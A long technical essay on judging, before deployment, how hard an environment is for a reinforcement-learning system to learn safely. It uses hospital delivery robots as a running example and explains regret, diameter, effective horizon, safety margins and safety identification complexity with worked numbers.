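# Measuring how hard a deployment environment is to learn safely before deploying

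## What it means for an environment to be hard to learn safely

Some machines keep learning after release, and those that learn by trial and error make some of their mistakes on real people and equipment. Limiting the harm from these mistakes is the problem of safe exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour. The same learning method can be nearly harmless in one environment and ruinous in another, so it would be useful to know which kind an environment is before deployment.

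### A robot's first day in a new hospital

Hospitals already use delivery robots to carry specimens to the laboratory and to move empty beds between floors, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). A robot new to a hospital has to do more than drive down the corridor. It also depends on people to load it, empty it and sometimes wipe it down, which is why Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, treat every robot trip as a request to the staff for help. They cite a field study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff in one hospital unit welcomed a robot that staff in another resented, depending on their workload and the interruptions it caused.

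Suppose the robot learns its routes and timing from experience. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and gets observations from, including corridors, lifts, doors and nurses. Theorists describe an environment by its states (the robot is at lift B with a blood sample aboard, and the lift is full), the actions available (wait, take the ramp, call a porter) and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The *reward* is the score the robot earns as it works, such as one point for each on-time delivery. States, actions, probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

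The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on score penalties to prevent harm, because a system that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose the collision if the expected reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. The score can also leave out harm altogether. Siwek and Świetlicka replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in a simulation. A dispatch rule that minimised lateness started 46% of its robot trips when no porter was free to help, compared with 18% under random selection.

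So the usual framework keeps two separate accounts. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds to the MDP a cost, which counts harm, and a harm limit d. The aim is to find the policy π that will

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) the expected total cost. The limit in this version applies to an average, so a policy can respect it and still have a terrible Tuesday. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect other definitions, among them a required probability of staying under the limit and a rule that the system never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe. A hospital that picks a stricter definition gives its robot a harder learning problem without moving a single wall.

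Two numbers describe how difficult the learning is. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. *Regret* is the learner's total shortfall during learning, compared with the best permitted policy. If the best permitted policy makes 95 deliveries a day on time, and the robot manages 80, 88 and 93 on its first three days, its regret so far is 15 + 7 + 2 = 24 deliveries. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) explains that sample complexity doesn't count the rewards lost during learning, so a learner judged by it can explore more aggressively.

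Neither number includes harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a condition to regret: expected harm, C(π), must stay at or below a limit, d, in every episode of learning, including the first. The robot may make late deliveries while it learns, but its expected harm may not exceed the limit. *Learning safely* means finding a good policy while keeping the harm done during learning within a stated limit.

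### Four things "difficult" can mean

Someone who calls a hospital a difficult place for a robot may mean that the task is hard even for those who know how to do it, that it is hard to learn, that it is hard to learn without doing harm, or that a single failure would be very bad. People often confuse these meanings, but even in simple examples a task can be difficult in one sense and not in another.

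Suppose a hospital has a supply cupboard with a four-digit keypad that never locks anyone out, and a plant room with two unmarked switches. Anyone who knows the cupboard's code can open it in two seconds. Learning the code by trial takes about 5,000 attempts on average, out of 10,000 possible codes, and every failed attempt is harmless. In the plant room, one switch resets a stalled lift and the other cuts the power to intensive care. Flicking a switch is no harder than pressing keys, and one flick reveals which switch is which. But a learner who can only find out by trying has an even chance of cutting the power, whichever switch they try first. The cupboard is thousands of times harder by sample complexity, but the switches are harder to learn safely.

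The severity of a possible failure is separate from how hard an environment is to learn safely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, gives the example of a quadcopter. A crash might destroy it, but when it is far from the ground it may be able to explore safely, because a human or a backup policy has time to step in. By contrast, the delivery robot does little harm each time it interrupts a nurse, but it may need a great many interruptions to learn which wards can spare someone at which hours, and a tight limit on interruptions makes that learning slow.

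Theorists have sometimes made assumptions that remove the difference between learning and learning safely. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that most exploration algorithms rely on ergodicity for their strong guarantees, which means roughly that the learner can always get back to where it was. This assumption fails for a robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell.

### Difficult for whom

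What a learner already knows can greatly change how hard an environment is to learn. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave people a platform game without instructions. Players finished it in 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. The researchers then redrew the game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, enemies, keys or platforms, but kept its underlying structure and shortest route. Players now took 20 minutes and died 40 times. If deaths count as harm, learning the redrawn game was about twelve times as harmful.

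That game was too large for the learning algorithms of the time, but Dubey and colleagues also tested a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 inputs with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with scrambled ones. A learning algorithm needed about four million in both versions. Scrambling the graphics didn't slow it down because it had no prior knowledge of the world, such as what a ladder is, to begin with.

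Even when a simulator is too inaccurate to supply a policy that works in reality, it can supply policies for exploring the real environment. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm push a puck. A policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials, because the simulator was slightly wrong and the task needed precision. The researchers then used the same simulator to train policies only to explore well, ran those on the real arm, and learned the task from the data. This worked six times out of six. They also prove that, in a certain class of environments and with a simulator close enough to reality, this approach can reduce the growth in required data from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task.

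A known safe fallback also makes safe learning easier. The method of Wendl and colleagues uses a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or old data, as its fallback. Before each action, the algorithm adds the harm already counted in that run to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the fallback takes over after the action. If the total reaches the harm limit, the fallback takes over immediately. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, the method earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout training.

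The learner may also have a *mentor*, a person or system it can ask what to do instead of trying an action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn in ordinary, harmless conditions, their algorithm makes both the rate of asking and the risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own shrink towards zero over time.

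Any measure of how hard an environment is to learn safely needs to be reported with who is learning and what help they have. A hospital is easier to learn safely for a robot with a good map and a porter it can call for help than for a robot without them, so a measurement made for the first robot may be worthless for the second.

### The case for measuring in advance

The claim that someone can estimate the difficulty before deployment rests on three premises:

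1. Environments differ in some definite property that governs how hard safe learning is.
2. Measuring that property costs less, in effort and in harm, than learning the task outright.
3. The measured value still holds at full scale.

All three are true for the keypad. Anyone who knows that the code has four digits can work out, before pressing a key, that there are 10,000 possible codes, and that number stays the same however many people use the cupboard. Hospitals fit this description less well.

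On the first premise, theorists have proposed many *problem-dependent measures*, numbers computed from a particular environment that say how much data or error learning it must involve. It is less clear whether these measures govern difficulty for modern learners. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) tests how well three of them, together with the type of game and the form of the learner's observations, predict the regret of a neural-network learner. The combined model explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate fits explained 60% for learners that received a plain list of numbers and 30% for learners that received images of the same games. Fits within a single family of games explained between 42% and 96%. These are simple linear fits to four families of games, so they hardly refute the premise. They suggest that any governing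 property belongs jointly to the environment and the learner's view of it, and that a measure may work well among similar environments and badly across different ones.

Queues are a clear problem for the third premise in hospitals. Two robots may never have to wait for a lift that twenty would block. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, note that adding robots can move a queue without resolving its cause. An accurate measurement of difficulty with two robots could be of little use for predicting the difficulty with a fleet.

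### The circularity objection

The second premise faces an objection in principle. Measuring how dangerous an environment is requires data from it, and collecting that data requires acting there before anyone knows which actions are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues point out that if a learner can only try actions directly, any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and the learner has no way to predict which. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge, some violations of the safety requirement during training are inevitable.

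The objection is too strong as a general claim, because people often learn about dangerous things without getting hurt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Choosing the book takes very little prior knowledge. With the two switches in the plant room, the sensible way to measure is to ask an electrician. The objection does hold for a learner that starts with no knowledge and can learn only by acting.

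A weaker version of the circularity remains and is harder to avoid. Each way around the circularity relies on an assumption about the environment. Wendl and colleagues assume that the fallback policy is safe there, and that known bounds limit how abruptly harm can change from one situation to the next. Wagenmaker and colleagues need a simulator that differs from reality by no more than a certain amount. Plaut and colleagues need what they call local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. For a new hospital, checking such assumptions takes some data from that hospital. The question is then how much exposure the checking requires compared with learning the task itself. Gu and colleagues list the amount of data needed to find a safe policy among the basic questions of the field, and remark that few studies have focused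 on it.

### Where information can come from before full deployment

The available sources differ in how many people they expose to the machine's errors. Prior knowledge exposes nobody. It includes floor plans, the number of lifts, shift rosters, and reports from hospitals that already have robots. However, Siwek and Świetlicka warn that the results in such reports do not transfer directly to another hospital unless its workflow and resources are comparable.

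In simulation, too, the robot can crash any number of times without harm, but the results depend on numbers that someone has to choose. In one scenario of Siwek and Świetlicka's dispatch study, with people doing all the carrying, raising the assumed lift capacity from two to four cut late deliveries from 55.11% to 3.18%. Small errors in the simulator also compound over the steps of a task. By a standard result that Wagenmaker and colleagues restate, the best policy from a simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to 2H²ε, where H is the number of steps in the task and ε bounds how far the simulator's transition probabilities are from the real ones. For a task of 100 steps, worth at most 100 points, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is no more than 20 points.

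Logged data come from people or machines that were already working in the real environment. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which an algorithm must use a fixed set of records collected under some earlier policy to find a policy that keeps expected harm under a threshold. Logs contain little about actions nobody tried, and they often lack other information too. The Freiburg records contain requests and routes but no completion times, staffing, contents, priorities or deadlines, so Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume those.

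A pilot is a small trial that puts the robot among hospital staff before the main deployment. *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (mskagency.ru, 2026), published by the city's news agency, reports that Moscow began one in March 2026 with three robots in each of two hospitals. In three months the robots in one hospital made 2,685 deliveries over 1,682 kilometres, and those in the other made 1,905 over 360 kilometres. That is about 630 metres per delivery against 190, so the two environments differed threefold even on this simple measure. The published figures cover successful deliveries, tonnes carried and staff hours saved, but not failed trips, collisions or blocked doorways. A third hospital would need those counts to judge how hard its own wards will be to learn safely.

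Of the five sources, staged release exposes the most people. The robot goes to one ward, then a floor, then the whole building, and at each step the hospital decides whether to continue, stop or go back. It is the only source that eventually includes real traffic at full volume, but the hospital gets that measurement only after the robot is already in use throughout the building.

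## Measures of difficulty when errors are cheap

Most theoretical work on the first premise, that some definite property governs difficulty, is about learners whose mistakes only lose them points. Conserva and Rauber sort the resulting measures by two kinds of difficulty. *Visitation difficulty* is how hard it is to reach the states where there is something to learn, such as a ward behind a lift that rarely comes. *Estimation difficulty* is how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones, for instance when two routes are almost equally fast.

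### Getting around

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the *diameter*. For every pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the longest of these shortest travel times:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

In a corridor of ten rooms, where a robot moves one room per step, D is 9. If its wheels jam half the time, each move takes two steps on average and D is 18. If the door to one room locks permanently behind the robot, D is infinite. Jaksch and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most of order D·S·√(A·T), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(D·S·A·T).

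The diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so it can greatly exaggerate what a wrong turn costs. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that regret depends on the reward lost while recovering from a bad state, and the *optimal bias span* measures this loss. The bias h(s) of a state is the total reward the best policy collects from there, over and above its long-run average. The span is the difference between the best and worst states:

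H = max h(s) − min h(s).

Suppose a robot earns one point per step on its best ward and gets stranded 100 steps away. If it earns nothing on the way back, the span and the diameter are both 100. If it does small jobs worth 0.9 points per step on the way back, it loses 10 points, so the span is 10 but the diameter is still 100. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives a more extreme example, a chain of states in which one transition almost never succeeds. With ten states, two actions and a target accuracy of 0.01, its formula gives a diameter of 3,209 and a span of at most 10.

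*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) proves that a learner can get within ε of the best average reward with about S·A·H/ε² samples, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A) and ε = 0.1, a span (H) of 10 requires roughly 400,000 samples and a span of 20 requires 800,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But this learner has a simulator that can start from any state, which removes visitation difficulty. Learners that have to travel between states can also benefit from a small span if they know an upper bound on it beforehand, but finding such a bound from data is a separate problem.

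The *mixing time* is the number of steps a policy takes before its starting state has little effect on its current state. Precisely, it is the smallest n for which, from any starting state, the distribution over states after n steps is within 0.25 of the long-run distribution in total variation distance. A robot that switches between two wards with probability 1/4 at each step has a mixing time of 1, and one that switches with probability 1/100 has a mixing time of 35. A robot that strictly alternates between the wards has an infinite mixing time, because its position always depends on where it began, even though the two wards are easy to learn. Conserva and Rauber consider the longest mixing time over all policies a poor measure of difficulty, because a learner can choose where to go. It does limit the span, which is at most eight times the mixing time according to Zurek and Chen.

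### Telling good actions from bad

The *suboptimality gap* of an action is the reward a learner loses by taking it once and acting perfectly afterwards:

Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

The gap of action a in state s is Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where V*(s) is the expected total reward from s under the best policy and Q*(s,a) is the same total if the learner takes a first. If 90% of deliveries arrive on time by the lift and 80% by the ramp, the ramp's gap is 0.1 deliveries. The usual measure of difficulty is the sum of 1/Δ over all suboptimal actions. The number of trials needed to detect a gap grows as 1/Δ², and each trial of the worse action loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss grows as 1/Δ. A gap of 0.1 contributes 10 to the sum, and a gap of 0.01 contributes 100.

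This sum can mislead when a nearly optimal policy is good enough. If every route is within 0.01 of the best, the robot can pick one at random and do fine. Conserva and Rauber therefore expect sample complexity to fall in many cases where the sum rises.

The *environmental value norm* measures how much luck in the next step can change the robot's prospects:

C = max over (s,a) of the standard deviation of V(s′),

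where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, and V is usually the value under the best policy. If a lift stops half the time at a floor worth 10 points and half the time at a floor worth nothing, C is 5. If both floors are worth 10 points, C is 0, however erratic the lift.

An environment can be easy in one of these ways and hard in the other. Suppose a robot can reach a hospital roof only when a goods lift stops for it, which happens with probability 1/1,000 each minute. The roof has two chutes, one that always delivers a blood sample and one that never does. After using either chute, the robot returns to the lobby. In a second hospital, the robot is always beside two chutes, one that delivers 51% of samples and one that delivers 50%.

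| | Chutes on the roof | Chutes side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Longest expected travel time | 1,000 minutes | none |
| Sum of 1/Δ | 1 | 100 |
| Value norm | 0.03 | 0 |
| Effort to find the better chute | 2 samples, about 2,000 minutes of waiting | about 40,000 samples |

The last figure is for a difference of two standard errors. The value norm is zero in the second hospital because that hospital has only one state and this version of the measure leaves out randomness in the rewards. Conserva and Rauber list this as a weakness of almost all measures computed from value functions.

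Some measures combine the two kinds of difficulty. The core term of the *gap-visitation complexity* is 1/(w·Δ²), where w is the probability of reaching the action in a given run and Δ is the action's gap. An action with a gap of 0.1 that comes up in 2% of runs contributes 1/(0.02 × 0.01), or 5,000. The gap-visitation complexity applies only to tasks of fixed length, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

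*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) shows that if a learner can get from any state to any other, the lowest achievable regret in the very long run grows as K(M)·log T, where T is the number of steps and K(M) is a constant for the environment M. This constant is the smallest total of suboptimality gaps a learner can incur while gathering enough evidence against every rival environment that looks the same under the best policies but calls for different ones. The first premise is therefore true for this kind of difficulty. However, Boone also shows that K(M) is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the environment can make it jump.

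### Testing the measures on small environments

Conserva and Rauber built a benchmark, Colosseum, to compare three of the measures with how hard environments are for learners in practice. In a small grid world, they varied the size of the grid and how often the agent's chosen action failed, and recorded the regret of a learner tuned to each version. The diameter rose faster than regret as actions failed more often, but more slowly than regret as the grid grew. The value norm fell as the environment became more random, because neighbouring states became more alike in value.

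They also ran standard algorithms on four sets of twenty environments, chosen to differ in diameter and value norm. In the set with the clearest comparison, the regret of Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm rose with both measures, while a large value norm hurt two other algorithms more. Average regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm and 0.85 for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values. The measures had some predictive value, but they did not account for this large difference between learners.

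### The effective horizon

Most modern learners use neural networks and explore more or less at random. In theory this should fail on long tasks, but in practice it often works. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) used 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of video games, to investigate why. They listed every state of every game, up to tens of millions, to compute the measures of difficulty exactly.

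They found that in 104 of the 155 environments, a learner could act perfectly by choosing at each step the action that would turn out best if it acted at random from then on. PPO, a popular neural-network algorithm, solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

The *effective horizon* generalises this. Imagine an algorithm that tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. For a task of T steps it uses T²·A^H steps of experience, where

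H = k + log_A m,

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible. If only one sequence of T actions earns anything, H is about T, and the learner has to try nearly everything. If every correct action earns a point, H hardly depends on T. It stays small even if all those points arrive at the end, because random playouts still pick them up.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an H of at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN, another neural-network algorithm, both needed fewer than 1.5 million. The estimate from H was therefore more than a hundred times too high, but far closer than the worst-case estimate.

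The effective horizon did better at ranking environments by the experience the two algorithms needed:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the task length | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Time for random actions to cover everything | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
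| The other algorithm's own result | 0.77 | 0.77 |

These correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. Still, the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did, which is impressive for a number computed without training either one.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to environments with randomness. They modified the same games to repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step, and wrote an algorithm that succeeds efficiently only if the effective horizon is short and a neural network can learn the values of random play. The algorithm solved 69 games, while PPO solved 96 and DQN solved 76. PPO or DQN also solved every game it solved.

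*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the random-play property holds for language models learning to solve maths problems marked right or wrong. The value of a next word is the chance of reaching a correct answer if all later words are chosen at random. This is zero only if no correct answer remains possible, so a model that always picks the highest-valued word never makes a correct answer impossible. The problem can still be hard to learn, because random words almost never form a correct proof, much as random moves almost never succeed in the game where only one sequence earns anything. He and colleagues rely on an already trained model to find correct answers.

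### Why measures made for tables fail neural networks

The effective horizon was one of the predictors that explained only 9% of the variation in a neural network's regret in the study by Conserva and colleagues. This may be because they used their software, Pharos, to change what the learner observed while keeping the game fixed. They trained DQN on each game twice, once with images and once with a list of numbers describing the state. The games were small grids and frozen lakes with fewer than 100 states, and versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions.

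On one four-by-four grid, DQN scored 0.10 when it learned from images and 1.00 when it learned from numbers. On one version of Breakout, it did better with images, scoring 49.8 compared with 34.4 from numbers. The diameter, the gaps and the effective horizon depend only on a game's states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so they are the same whether DQN learns from images or numbers. No formula based on these measures alone could have predicted either difference.

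A learner that keeps a table has to learn about every state separately, so the difficulty depends on how many states there are and how far apart they are. A neural network that learns to dodge cars in one lane of Freeway may be able to dodge them in the others. Theorists have measures for learners that generalise in this way, but Conserva and colleagues found none that was practical. For example, the eluder dimension can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network.

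The useful predictors also varied by game. All three measures helped on frozen lakes, but only the type of observation helped in Freeway. In the plain grids, the diameter helped, but the fit did not capture the effect of penalties, which is worrying for safety.

This poor result doesn't quite contradict the correlation of 0.81. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked solved games by the experience needed, whereas Conserva and colleagues fitted straight lines to regret across both types of observation. A measure can rank environments in roughly the right order and still be useless for predicting the amount of regret in any one of them.

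An alternative is to skip the table and sample the environment with random policies. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested two such measures on simulated robot arms reaching for a target. They ran 10,000 untrained neural networks on each task. One measure, *policy information capacity*, is how much information a network's weights carry about its score, and a higher value is supposed to mean an easier task. When the reward increased as the arm got closer to the target, an arm with one joint scored 4.01 or 4.15, depending on its length, and an arm with two joints scored 4.20. By this measure the two-joint arm was the easiest, but a trained learner took longest on it.

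The second measure uses information about near-perfect performance instead of the score. It rated the two-joint task as easier when the arm got credit only for reaching the target, although the standard learner failed to solve that version. Both measures still ranked the three arms correctly within it. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks are rarely close to a good policy, and note that neither measure accounts for how hard the states are to reach.

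### Few errors, but terrible ones

All these measures concern sample complexity or regret. An environment can look easy by these measures even though learning it requires a few disasters, as with the two switches in the plant room.

Suppose a robot carries oxygen cylinders from the same storeroom to a ward and has to choose between a corridor and a ramp. It delivers 95% of cylinders on time by the corridor, and the rest arrive late. It delivers 70% on time by the ramp, but on the other 30% of trips the cylinder rolls off and injures someone. The score counts only on-time deliveries. The ramp's on-time rate is lower by Δ = 0.25, so the sum of 1/Δ is 4. About 17 trips by each route are enough to separate the two rates by two standard errors, and the 17 trips by the ramp injure about five people.

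If the hospital had a second corridor instead of the ramp, where 94% of cylinders arrived on time and nobody got hurt, the sum of 1/Δ would rise to 100 and the robot would need about 4,200 trips by each route. It would also lose about 42 deliveries while learning, compared with 4 in the hospital with the ramp. By all three measures, the hospital without the ramp is harder to learn, even though nobody gets hurt there.

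Another problem with the effective horizon is that it is short when random actions quickly reveal the best one. That is useful in Freeway, where mistakes do no harm, but in a hospital it may only mean that the robot will reach a hazard, such as a ramp, early.

Including injuries in the score doesn't fix this. If each injury subtracts 100 points, the ramp's gap grows to about 30 and the sum of 1/Δ falls from 4 to 0.03, so the hospital looks more than a hundred times easier. Boone shows that expected regret is, up to a bounded error, the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, so one trip by the ramp now adds about as much regret as 3,000 trips by the slightly slower corridor. If each injury subtracts 1,000 points, the sum of 1/Δ falls by another factor of ten, but the robot still learns about the ramp by injuring someone on it.

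## Measures of difficulty in finding out which actions are safe

A learner that tracks harm separately from reward has to find out which behaviour stays within the harm limit, and it can't learn this from rewards. Theorists have linked the difficulty of this task to two numbers. The *safety margin* is how far below the limit the learner can keep harm in a given environment. The *safety identification complexity* reflects how many tries it takes to recognise the actions that break the limit.

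### The safety margin

The safety margin, or Slater constant in technical papers, is the distance between the harm limit d and the expected harm of the safest policy:

ζ = d − min over π of C(π).

If a hospital allows its robot to interrupt staff five times a day on average, and the most careful policy still interrupts them three times, the margin is two interruptions a day.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how the margin affects sample complexity. Their learner has a simulator that can start from any state. It must return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best permitted policy's. In the relaxed version of the task, the returned policy may exceed the harm limit by up to ε. In the strict version, it may not exceed the limit at all. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained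 MDPs*, extended the result to a learner without a simulator, which has to act its way from state to state in runs of H steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two tasks require:

| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a simulator | S·A / ((1−γ)³·ε²) | S·A / ((1−γ)⁵·ε²·ζ²) |
| Runs in the environment itself | S·A·H³ / ε² | S·A·H⁵ / (ε²·ζ²) |

S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that gives each later step less weight, so 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter and takes the place of H.

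The relaxed figures are the same as for ordinary learning with no harm limit. The strict figures are larger by a factor of (H/ζ)², where H is the number of steps in a run and ζ is the margin. For runs of 100 steps with at most one unit of harm per step, a margin of two requires 2,500 times as much data, and halving the margin to one quadruples that to 10,000 times.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the strict figure in the worst case. Liu and colleagues point out that this limit must also apply to learners without a simulator, because any such learner could be run inside one.

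### Why half the margin takes four times the data

A learner's estimates of harm are always slightly off, so it has to aim below the limit to be sure of obeying it. Suppose the limit in the hospital is five interruptions a day. The best permitted policy makes 95 deliveries a day and causes exactly five interruptions, while the most careful policy makes 55 deliveries and causes three. If the robot uses the careful policy one day in 20, it averages 4.9 interruptions a day, which leaves a buffer of 0.1, but it makes two fewer deliveries a day on average.

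Now suppose the most careful policy causes four interruptions, so the margin is one. To keep the same buffer of 0.1, the hospital must use that policy one day in ten, which means four fewer deliveries. If it will give up only two deliveries, the buffer shrinks to 0.05, and the hospital must know the average number of interruptions twice as precisely. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 2, reducing the standard error from 0.1 to 0.05 increases the data needed from 400 days to 1,600.

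In general, a buffer of Δ reduces reward by at most H·Δ/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the buffer can be no larger than ε·ζ/H, and the data needed to measure harm that finely grows as 1/Δ². The relaxed task needs no buffer, because the learner's errors fall within the violation the hospital tolerates.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same pattern for systems that run indefinitely and are judged by long-run averages. With a simulator, and under a technical condition on variance, the relaxed task takes about S·A·(span + B)/ε² samples, and the strict task takes 1/ζ² times as many. The span is an upper limit on the bias span of every deterministic policy, for both reward and harm. B is an upper limit on the expected time any of those policies takes to settle into the states it will keep revisiting. Harm is measured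 per step, so the margin ζ lies between 0 and 1. If the relaxed task takes 400,000 samples, the strict task takes 40 million with a margin of 0.1 and 160 million with a margin of 0.05.

Hospitals usually have more than one limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows in proportion to the number of limits in the relaxed task, and with the cube of that number in the strict task. Three separate limits, on collisions, interruptions and blocked doors, would multiply the strict task's requirement by 27 compared with a single limit. This is a guarantee for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need less data.

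### What the margin leaves out

These results are less reassuring than they sound, because "no violation" applies only to the policy the learner produces at the end. Vaswani and colleagues' learner gathers data in a simulator, where violations do no real harm. Liu and colleagues' learner gathers data in the real environment and can break the limit while doing so. They also count violations in a way that lets a careful run offset a harmful one.

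Even the final policy can break the safety limit. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it used while learning, including the earliest and worst. The mixture obeys the limit on average because the algorithm chooses later policies to stay below it. In Wei and colleagues' version, the robot draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. A hospital could therefore be left with a policy that breaks the limit every day, and the guarantee would still hold because it covers only the average over possible draws.

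The margin also depends little on the environment when doing nothing is harmless. A robot that stays in its cupboard all day interrupts nobody, so the safest policy causes no harm and the margin equals the limit the hospital chose. That margin is the same whether or not the hospital has dangerous ramps. A learner can estimate it from data, but would learn nothing about the ramps by doing so. The margin is more informative where inaction does harm, as when a driverless car stops on a motorway.

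### Dead ends

Telling the two hospitals apart requires a measure defined for individual actions. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, propose one for environments where the limit applies to every action separately. Each action a in state s has an expected harm c(s,a) between 0 and 1, which must not exceed the limit τ. Low harm from one action can't offset excess harm from another. The *cost gap* of an action that breaks the limit is c(s,a) − τ.

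An action can be harmless and still be unsafe because of where it leads. Suppose a hospital lets its robot get in someone's way on up to half its moves, so τ = 0.5. Riding the goods lift bothers nobody, but once in 100 rides the lift takes the robot to a basement with two exits, and on either one the robot gets in someone's way 60% of the time. The robot will break the limit whichever exit it takes, so the basement is a dead end and riding the lift is unsafe.

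Zuo and colleagues find such actions by working backwards from the end of a run:

1. After the last step, every state counts as safe.
2. At each earlier step, an action is safe if its own expected harm is at most τ and every state it might lead to is safe.
3. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

The safe states and actions, and the moves between them, make up the *safe subgraph*. A policy that stays inside it never breaks the limit.

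A learner that skips this backward reasoning can do badly. Zuo and colleagues tested a learner that judged each action only by that action's own harm, in a five-step environment where a high-reward branch led to a dead end three moves later. Over 10,000 runs, it entered the branch an average of 9,910 times after it had enough data to recognise the dead end, and its total harm above the limit was 1,994. A learner that reasoned backwards never entered the branch again after that point, and its total was 12.

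### Safety identification complexity

Zuo and colleagues give every unsafe action a score, κ, that reflects how many tries it takes to recognise the action as unsafe. If the action itself breaks the limit, the score depends on its cost gap:

κ(s,a) = 1 / (c(s,a) − τ)².

If the action stays within the limit but can lead to a dead end s′, the score is

κ(s,a) = κ(s′) / P(s′|s,a),

where P(s′|s,a) is the chance of ending up in s′ and κ(s′) is the sum of the scores of all the actions there. The learner has to rule out every action in a state before it knows that the state is a dead end. If an action can lead to several dead ends, the formula uses the one with the lowest result, because finding one is enough.

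Each of the two ways out of the basement has a cost gap of 0.1 and scores 1/0.1² = 100, so the basement scores 200. The robot reaches the basement once in 100 rides, so the lift scores 200/0.01 = 20,000.

The safety identification complexity, 𝒞, is the sum of the scores of all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. A safe policy can't reach the basement, so the basement contributes to the sum only through the lift. The sum can leave out such states because the first unsafe action in any run comes after a series of safe ones.

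This measure correctly ranks the two hospitals where a robot carries oxygen cylinders, which the sum of 1/Δ ranked in the wrong order. With a limit of 1%, the ramp, where 30% of trips injured someone, has a cost gap of 0.29 and scores about 12. The hospital with a second corridor instead of the ramp has no unsafe actions and scores 0.

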